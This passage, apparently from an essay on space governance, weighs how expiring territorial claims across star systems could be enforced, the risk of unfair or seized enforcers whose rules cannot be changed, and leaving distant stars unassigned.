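An expiry date therefore needs an enforcer already in the colony, such as a nightwatchman, and whoever controls it might mistakenly give it rules that are unfair or protect the wrong owner. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send it new instructions, but someone who seized control of those authorities could change the rules everywhere. If nobody could change the rules, any original mistake would last as long as the enforcer.

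Leaving some territory unassigned avoids part of this difficulty, because it can be assigned later without evicting anyone. An authority that divided only the nearest stars could still change its mind about the rest, as long as it could keep anyone from settling them first.
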